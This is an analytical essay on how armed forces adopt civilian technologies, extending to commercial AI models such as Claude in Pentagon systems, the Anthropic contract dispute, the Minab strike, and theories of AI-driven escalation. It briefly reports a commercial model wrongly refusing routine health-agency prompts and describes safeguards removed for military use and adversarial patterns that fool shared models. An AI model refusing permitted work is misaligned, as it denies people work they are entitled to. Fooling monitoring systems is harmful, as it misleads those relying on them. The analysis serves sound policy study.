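Governments sometimes pay for civilian capacity partly because they expect to need it in a war. France did so with its frontier railways. Britain later financed "shadow factories" to expand aircraft production, and electrical companies ran some of them. These subsidies often serve other purposes too, such as jobs, trade or prestige.

Finally, some people stand to gain careers or sales from military uses and argue for them. In 1890 Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians, and a few years after the First World War Groves was promoting the bomber in Britain. Others resist military uses for similar reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. British admirals had built their careers on battleships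 and mainly wanted aircraft to help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields.

Nobody has measured these causes on a common scale, so any comparison of their strength is a matter of judgement:

| Cause | Railways | Electricity | Aircraft | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap existing capacity | Strong: armies ran on commercial lines | Strong in wartime: governments redirected power and factories | Weak before 1914, moderate later: airliners became stopgap bombers | Absent in the 1940s, moderate later: India used a research reactor |
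| Shared skills and materials | Moderate: armies needed railway staff, but also wagons and supply troops | Strong: the same electricians, current and parts | Strong until the late 1930s: the same pilots, engines and factories | Strong: the same uranium and plutonium plants |
| Fear of a rival | Strong: France, Germany and Russia watched each other's lines | Moderate: navies copied each other | Strong: governments feared surprise bombing | Strong: the Allies feared a German bomb, and India feared China |
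| Subsidy with war in view | Strong in France and Russia | Weak before 1914, except in Russia | Moderate: subsidies also served trade and prestige | Strong: several early reactors made both electricity and plutonium |
| Promotion by firms and officers | Moderate: writers and businessmen came before most soldiers | Strong: naval inventors and manufacturers | Strong: air officers and aircraft makers | Weak: physicists and officials led |

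Electricity entered military use with little subsidy and without an arms race like the one over railways. Companies were already improving it for their own customers, and each new use was cheap enough for a navy to try. Fission had no civilian industry in the 1940s, so the American government had to pay for nearly everything, which it did because it feared a rival. Fear of a rival can therefore make up for the lack of a civilian industry, but a technology can also enter military use without that fear.

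### Who gains when the technology is civilian

Researchers disagree about whether civilian technologies make armed forces more equal. Drezner (2019) wrote in *Technological change and international relations*, in a line quoted by Ding and Dafoe, that general-purpose technology "has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". He uses "prestige tech" to mean projects, such as space programmes, that are expensive to start and depend on governments. Private companies want to sell general-purpose technologies as widely as possible, and foreign rivals want to copy them.

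Horowitz similarly argues that commercial demand for fast shipping spread railways so widely in the nineteenth century that no country could hold a lasting lead in them. Ding and Dafoe present him as supporting the levelling view, though they acknowledge in a footnote that he also gives reasons to doubt it. He describes two possible futures for AI. If armed forces can use programs much like commercial ones, the technology will spread quickly and the gaps between those forces will narrow. But the leading powers will keep their advantage if the most important military programs have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, which no company needs.

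Computing costs matter in both futures. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that training an advanced program takes expensive hardware but running it takes much less. A country that could not afford to develop such a program might still copy or buy one. This was truer of the image-recognition software of that time than of today's large language models, which also need a lot of computing power to run.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as having a technology. A navy that buys one dynamo has electricity if a purchase is enough to count. Ding and Dafoe do not count this as adoption, because the navy still lacks the people and industry to use electricity throughout its ships. Both sides can be right about the same period, since many armies and navies quickly bought searchlights after 1870, while complete electrical systems spread slowly and unevenly.

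Horowitz puts more weight on organisation than Ding and Dafoe do. He points out that by the mid-nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together. Other armies then reorganised to do the same, and Prussia's advantage faded. An army that depends on a large electrical industry is harder to copy. A rival can rewrite its regulations in a few years but may need a generation to train enough engineers.

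Ding and Dafoe expect civilian technologies to help existing military powers keep their lead only if those powers also have the stronger civilian industry. If a rising country has more and better engineers, these technologies favour that country.

Ding later extended the theory to whole economies in a 2024 book. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses the book's main example from recent history. In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. Ding argues that Japan fell short because American firms put computers to use across the economy while Japanese firms did not. The political scientist David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States anyway. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached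 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, so the challenge was serious. Even if Ding is right, the example concerns economic growth, which does not always lead to a better army.

### What four cases can establish

People discussing AI and war cite railways, electricity, aircraft and fission because armed forces adopted them, so these cases are a biased sample for explaining why armed forces adopt technologies. Suppose 100 civilian technologies all share skills with military work, and armed forces adopt only four of them. Someone who studied just those four would find shared skills every time and might conclude that shared skills lead to adoption, even though armed forces adopted only 4% of the technologies that had them.

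The obvious remedy, studying technologies that armies left alone, is difficult because military repurposing includes taking over production capacity, and in a long enough war almost every industry would count as a case. In the Second World War, for example, American makers of refrigerators and washing machines switched to military goods. It is more useful to ask how soon armed forces convert a technology, how much of it they use and which of its possible uses fail. Electric death rays failed, as did electric drive for most surface warships. The many nuclear energy programmes in Miller's data that governments never turned towards weapons are also, in a sense, failed military uses. A case in which the expected result does not happen can be as informative as one in which it does, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, praise his use of Japan for this reason.

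Technology also moves from military to civilian use. Ding and Dafoe cite the economist Vernon Ruttan, whose *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) is one of several works on how military spending supported some general-purpose technologies in their early years. The US Army Signal Corps, for example, played an important part in developing the transistor, the small electronic switch that modern computers depend on. Ding and Dafoe answer that military funding is not necessary, because steam engines and electricity began commercially. But two of the four cases, aircraft and fission, had a military industry before they had a civilian one. A historian who started from the transistor and the reactor could write an equally plausible account of how civilians repurpose military technology.

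Four cases are also too few to separate five causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases are not independent either, because they involve the same few rival states and often the same wars. Success with one technology also sometimes depended on another, since electrical equipment went into aircraft and submarines.

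Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know that a technology transformed war will find causes for it. Drezner similarly objects to Ding's book that analysts can recognize a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. Wei and Solingen add that Ding does not say in advance which systems of education and training will spread a technology well. In his reply, Ding accepts part of this criticism but points to Petralia's method, which counts the different fields of the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This count can indicate wide usefulness before the technology's full effects appear. Researchers could use such a measure to choose many technologies without looking at their military history, and then count those that armed forces adopted.

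## How commercial AI models entered military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a large language model, in 2024, when an ordinary version was already available to the public online. Its maker, Anthropic, sells it mainly to businesses and the public. The government did not have to create the technology, as it had with fission, but it did have to get the model onto secure networks, connect it to military data and agree with Anthropic on what the armed forces could use it for. They failed to agree, and much of what the public knows about how a commercial model becomes part of a military system comes from the lawsuits that followed.

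### From public product to military component

A large language model needs many specialized chips to run, so the first step is usually to find a cloud company to host it in data centres reserved for government customers. In November 2024 the data analytics company Palantir announced that it would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, also through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

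A company and its product both need security approval. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025, its model Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work, including work with sensitive information. Classified networks require further approval. In June 2024, Anthropic said it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, on the government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service paper, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

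The military version also has to accept requests that the public version would refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The commercial version's safeguards can detect and sometimes block activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

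Before the Pentagon approves a new model, its staff and the cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work. Once in use, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. Updating it requires training a new model, which also has to pass the tests.

A model that finished training months ago has no information about where a ship was this morning. A data platform supplies current information by finding the relevant records and sending them to the model with the user's question, then displays the answer. The best-known military platform of this kind is Maven, which began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract.

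*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Palantir built the current version, the Maven Smart System, under a $1.3 billion contract. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single interface. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. It identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department figures cited in the article.

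The Pentagon has a simpler route for office work, the GenAI.mil platform, which gives staff access to several companies' models on unclassified systems. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described doing work in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, that took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox, and users could not build agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves. The models were similar to commercial ones, but the organisation had not yet adapted to them, much as some factories gained little from electric motors until they changed their layout.

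### The contracts and the tasks

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to develop AI agents for national security missions that the Pentagon did not specify.

These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's two-year contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the company's revenue in February 2026, when its sales were running at $14 billion a year, and about 0.2% by May, when they had passed $47 billion. Other customers were paying for nearly all of the model's development.

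By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, in its classified systems. Harris and Cho do not report how much these agreements are worth.

The Pentagon has not published a full list of what it does with the models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out. An appeals court order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, confirms that the department began using Claude in connection with various military operations in 2024, but this does not tell us what Claude did in them. The evidence for particular tasks varies in strength:

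| Task | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Technical support and finding files | Albon's reporting on generative AI tools in the armed services |
| Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations | Anthropic's own statement about Claude |
| A part in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 | Press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites |
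| Ranking targets in Maven and drafting legal justifications for strikes | Military Times |
| Choosing and attacking targets without a human operator | No publicly known use of Claude or any other frontier model as of April 2026 |

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Claude was therefore still part of Maven when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

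American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, credits Maven with making this possible by generating hundreds of strike coordinates. Maven probably did speed up the work, but there is no comparison with what the same staff could have done without it. The average also can't be used to work out how long anyone spent checking a target, since many teams worked at once and may have prepared some targets before the war.

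On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

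The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays what officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg. They said the school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed a wall, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when the war began.

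There were several chances to catch the mistake. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that some officers at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. If this is accurate, it is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed.

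Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack. Neither statement rules out that the software contributed. People entered the wrong information and approved the strike, but if the officials' account is right, some of them also assumed that Maven would have warned them. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, but the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. It is also unclear what, if anything, Claude did with this target.

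A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. That finding concerns the country's legal responsibility. Clarifying AI's role would require the Pentagon's records of what Maven displayed and what the officers did next.

### Two restrictions and a demand for any lawful use

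In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on military use with a contract term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He did not rule out such weapons in the future and said they might prove critical for national defence. Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought AI made new kinds possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent abuses. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

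The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that no company would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also had a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for an answer.

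Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to this use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the restrictions in its usage policy.

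Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have been stricter than the existing rules. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but according to the Congressional Research Service, this does not mean a person must approve each target. A commander can judge the situation, launch an autonomous weapon and let it select its targets. A contract for any lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon put Claude in such a weapon if officials approved it, while Anthropic's terms would not.

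The Pentagon's argument about authority is reasonable, since elected governments are accountable for wars in a way that companies are not. But authority does not determine whether the model works, and a manufacturer may know more than its customer about how its product fails. Refusing to supply a product for a particular use is also different from directing a military operation.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The second threat had a parallel in the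 Civil War, when Congress let the president take control of private railways.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

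### The split court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other. The two orders concerned separate designations, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the second undid the first. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, put Claude back on its lists.

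Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a war, but largely dropped this argument once it was clear that the company had no access to the models the Pentagon was using. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

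On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to regard continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to the summary of the opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the defence secretary's job. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on Reuters.

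Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had retaliated. Lin reasoned that all AI models are hard to inspect, so the Pentagon had no technical reason to single out Anthropic. Katsas instead worried at the May hearing that an unpredictable model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

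Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon began switching to other companies' models without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work and expected to finish by the end of the month. Palantir's work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he was not a neutral judge. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

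On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, basing the forecast on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The designation was still in force in late November.

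In an interview on 20 November, Michael repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic's general usage policy does prohibit designing weapons, but according to the court record, the company had given up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, and the disagreement was over the two it insisted on keeping.

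Civilian agencies were using Claude more while the defence department treated Anthropic as a security risk. On 27 October, Anthropic announced a deal that gave federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount, Business Today reported.

### Chinese and Ukrainian adoption

Chinese military researchers also use models that companies built for civilians. In 2024 a group that included researchers from military institutes described a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but anyone could download the model, so the company had no practical way to stop them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, but in July 2026 the trade publication C4ISRNet reported that Chinese researchers had used both companies' models to train AI systems for defence.

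Press reports in 2025 described Chinese military tenders for systems using DeepSeek, a model from a private Chinese company that anyone can download. Tenders are weaker evidence than contracts or accounts from users, because they show what an office wanted to buy, not whether anyone delivered it or soldiers found it useful. The public record of China's military AI contains nothing as detailed as the testimony in the Anthropic case.

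The small drone has been the most important civilian product in the war in Ukraine. Both armies have used camera drones from the Chinese company DJI to find targets and drop grenades. Ukrainian workshops also build attack drones with parts made for hobby drone racing. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept reaching both armies through other buyers. A seller can more easily restrict the use of a product that runs in a few approved data centres than one that thousands of people can buy in a shop.

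Ukrainian companies now add software that helps drones find and follow targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. His estimate covers his own field and does not come from a controlled test, but it suggests that image recognition works less well at the front than in demonstrations.

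### The causes of repurposing in the case of AI

Cheap existing capacity is the easiest to see in the case of AI of the five causes of military repurposing found in the earlier cases. Companies spent billions of dollars developing models that the Pentagon could then use for a small fraction of that sum. Shared skills and materials matter almost as much, since a model that summarises contracts for a law firm can also summarise intelligence reports, on the same kinds of chips. Companies and officials have also promoted military use. xAI announced a product line called Grok for Government as soon as it received its July 2025 contract, and Michael has pressed for the Pentagon to use several models at once.

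Military subsidy is a weak explanation for the models themselves, because the contracts are so small beside the companies' other revenue. It is a stronger explanation for Maven, because the Pentagon pays for it directly. The role of fear of a rival is harder to judge. It may well explain why the Pentagon hurried, but in the dispute with Anthropic its officials talked mostly about who should control the technology and whether their suppliers would keep up with the best models.

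In the earlier cases, some of the strongest resistance came from inside the armed forces. For example, some American naval officers resisted radio because they feared it would weaken their authority. In this case, the resistance came from a supplier, which accepted most military uses of its model, Claude, but refused two. The Pentagon had several other suppliers available, and it replaced Claude in most of its classified systems in about six months.

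## How conflict could start from AI components without a superintelligent agent

The accounts of the Minab strike describe an outdated database, targeting software and officers who were short of time, but no machine with plans of its own. Some researchers argue that AI systems with limited jobs, built into rival armed forces, could similarly lead to a war that no government had planned, because the systems react to each other, repeat the same mistake or leave people too little time to decide. No known war has started this way. The evidence consists of theory, near misses and comparisons with other automated systems, and it supports some parts of the argument much better than others.

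### Where the argument comes from

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described an alternative to the superintelligent agent, in which developers build many systems for particular tasks and combine them as needed. For example, a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler thinks such a collection could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, without acting as one. Maven fits this description fairly well, since it combines image recognition, a database and a language model. Drexler considers this arrangement safer than a single powerful agent, but warns that connected services could develop risky behaviour that nobody intended.

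He says little about how that might lead to war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) come closer to an answer in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observe that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person who could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation so that even competent, well-meaning people face pressure to make dangerous decisions. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

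Their main military example is the fear that AI could expose a rival's missiles and submarines, pushing the rival to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely even if none were used in the fighting. They also cite the railways of 1914, but acknowledge that historians dispute how much the timetables mattered.

Pressure can also make the AI itself more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off. They feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

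Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, asks why such pressures persist when individuals resist them. His simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch thinks competition can work like this on a much larger scale. He tells several versions of a story in which companies automate until people lose control of the economy. Whether managers or engineers are replaced first, the result is the same, because companies that automate less fall behind. Changing the behaviour of one company or one AI system would not stop the process.

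*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls this essentially the same idea as structural risk. Critch sees a difference in that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the feedback that keeps such a process going. His stories are about companies, but in a passage that Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes, he names wars and economies as the obvious examples. He assumes that competition always rewards more automation, which weakens his argument. But American naval officers delayed the full adoption of radio for about 15 years, and an army that fields an unreliable weapon may do worse than one that waits.

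The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, distinguishes catastrophes caused by "intermediary" systems from a takeover by a superintelligence. It describes two ways such systems could lead to nuclear escalation. Armed forces could build machine learning directly into nuclear command, or conventional systems that use AI, such as autonomous ships, could provoke a rival. The second could happen even if every nuclear power kept AI out of its nuclear command.

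### Less time to decide

Suppose a state buys software that finds its rival's mobile missile launchers in minutes instead of hours. The rival fears losing the launchers, so it orders its crews to be ready to fire sooner and cuts some of the steps for confirming an attack. The first state learns of this and shortens its own procedures. In a later crisis, a radar operator sees an ambiguous signal. Staff would once have spent an hour checking it, but now they have only a few minutes, and they act on what turns out to be a false alarm.

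Each government in this example behaves sensibly given what the other is doing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If his counterparts abroad reason the same way, a mistaken report that one side has automated could start the process.

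But faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. If detecting and analysing the launch takes ten minutes and sending out orders takes five, the president has 15 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to two minutes gives the president 23. The argument therefore also needs a reason why leaders would act earlier instead of using the extra time to think.

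States usually strike first in a crisis because they could lose their weapons if they wait, a problem known as a lack of crisis stability. AI makes this danger worse mainly where it helps one side find and destroy the other's forces, or where weapons arrive very quickly, as in cyber operations and short-range fighting. More time does not guarantee peace either, since ministers in 1914 had about a week to talk and many of them used it badly.

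### Automated systems that react to each other

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of an AI system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and fires back or recommends doing so. If the other side has a similar system, it may treat the return fire as an attack too. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) considers such interactions the greatest danger of military AI. He argues that they will be too complex to model, both among one country's military systems and, more importantly, between those of opposing countries.

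Speed is dangerous when the rules on both sides already lead to escalation, because it removes the time in which people could change them. If each side answers every move with one that is 10% stronger, the exchange is more than ten times as intense after 25 responses. If officials take a day to choose each response, that takes 25 days, and somebody will probably notice where things are heading. If machines respond every ten seconds, it takes about four minutes. But if each response is 10% weaker than the last, the exchange falls to a tenth of its original strength after 22 responses, and automation ends it sooner.

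The standard real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% at their lowest point and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators later found that a large investor had been selling $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to share prices, using a program that sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other, which increased the volume and so made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Eckersley instead emphasizes a single trader, working by hand, whose orders interacted with the algorithms, though how much he contributed is disputed. On either account, programs following their instructions produced a result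 their owners did not want.

In 2010 the programs could trade thousands of times a minute, in one shared marketplace, without human approval. Armies, however, are spread over long distances and have to move physical objects, and most require an officer's approval before they use force. Automatic weapons that don't need approval have existed for decades, but they mainly shoot down incoming missiles, so the exchange stops when no missiles are left. For a chain reaction to continue, both sides would have to let machines attack targets on the other's territory without human approval, which is currently the least likely step in the argument.

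If a chain reaction did begin in war, however, it would be much harder to undo than the market crash. The exchange where the contracts were traded paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Other exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators now use circuit breakers to take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, and that battlefields have nothing similar. He calls such a chain reaction in war a "flash war". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that nobody has a good answer to how leaders would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

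Uncrewed weapons may also change how willing people are to take risks. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that drones create a moral hazard because commanders may send a drone where they would not risk a pilot. The loss of a drone can also be easier to forgive. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but then called them off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Drones may therefore lead to more incidents while making each one less likely to grow into a war, and a single case cannot show which effect is larger.

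### Shared errors that look like confirmation

Officers who receive an alarming report usually look for a second source. This works only if the two sources err independently. Systems that use the same model or the same data can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes this problem in groups of AI agents: "In a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." A supervisor sees several confident, matching answers and no warning that anything is wrong.

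Suppose an alarm detects 99% of real attacks but also goes off on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack, and that an attack is under way on one occasion in 10,000. A million occasions would then include 100 attacks. The alarm would detect 99 of them, but it would also go off on 9,999 of the 999,900 peaceful occasions. Because attacks are so rare, only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, would be real, even though the alarm is "99% accurate".

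With a second alarm of the same quality whose errors are unrelated to the first's, both go off in about 98 of the 100 attacks. When the first gives a false alarm, the second also does so only 1% of the time, which leaves about 100 double false alarms. When both go off, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 out of 198, or about 50%.

If the two alarms share a single flaw that causes all their errors, they always go off together. The second alarm then adds no information, and the chance of an attack stays at about 1%. An officer who believes the alarms are independent will think an attack is fifty times as likely as it really is.

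| Alarms that go off | Chance of an attack if their errors are independent | Chance of an attack if they share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 5 | More than 99.99% | 1% |

Real systems would lie somewhere between the two columns, but even a small overlap in errors makes a double alarm much less reliable. If a tenth of each alarm's errors come from a shared flaw, there are about 1,080 double false alarms in a million occasions instead of 100. The chance of a real attack when both go off then falls from 50% to about 8%.

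The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 100, a single alarm raises it to 50%. This reasoning is correct, but it makes the same false alarm far more dangerous during a crisis than in calm periods.

Minab shows how shared data could have this effect. The main targeting database reportedly still listed the school as a military site, so ten different AI models that relied on it could all have misidentified the school. Models can share weaknesses as well as data. Eckersley describes a toy turtle that researchers marked so that image-recognition software identified it as a rifle. An enemy who found a pattern like that could fool every system built on the same software at once. The Pentagon now buys models from several companies, which should help, although models trained on much the same material may still make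 some of the same errors.

A shared error can start a war only if evidence from outside the shared part fails to expose it. The argument is weakest here, because early-warning systems use different kinds of sensor to catch such errors. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radars on the ground later detect the missile itself. In the example above, if a second, independent alarm stays silent when a real attack should have triggered it, it cancels the first and the chance of an attack returns to one in 10,000.

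### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system. Screens at the Pentagon and the bomber command showed the same attack, but they drew on the same source and so were not independent confirmation. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

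The following June, a 46-cent computer chip failed and produced another false warning of a missile attack. This time the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but the officers in charge soon suspected a fault because the displays made no sense. A failure that showed the same plausible number on every screen would have been harder to recognize, and well-designed software that shares data smoothly is more likely to fail that way.

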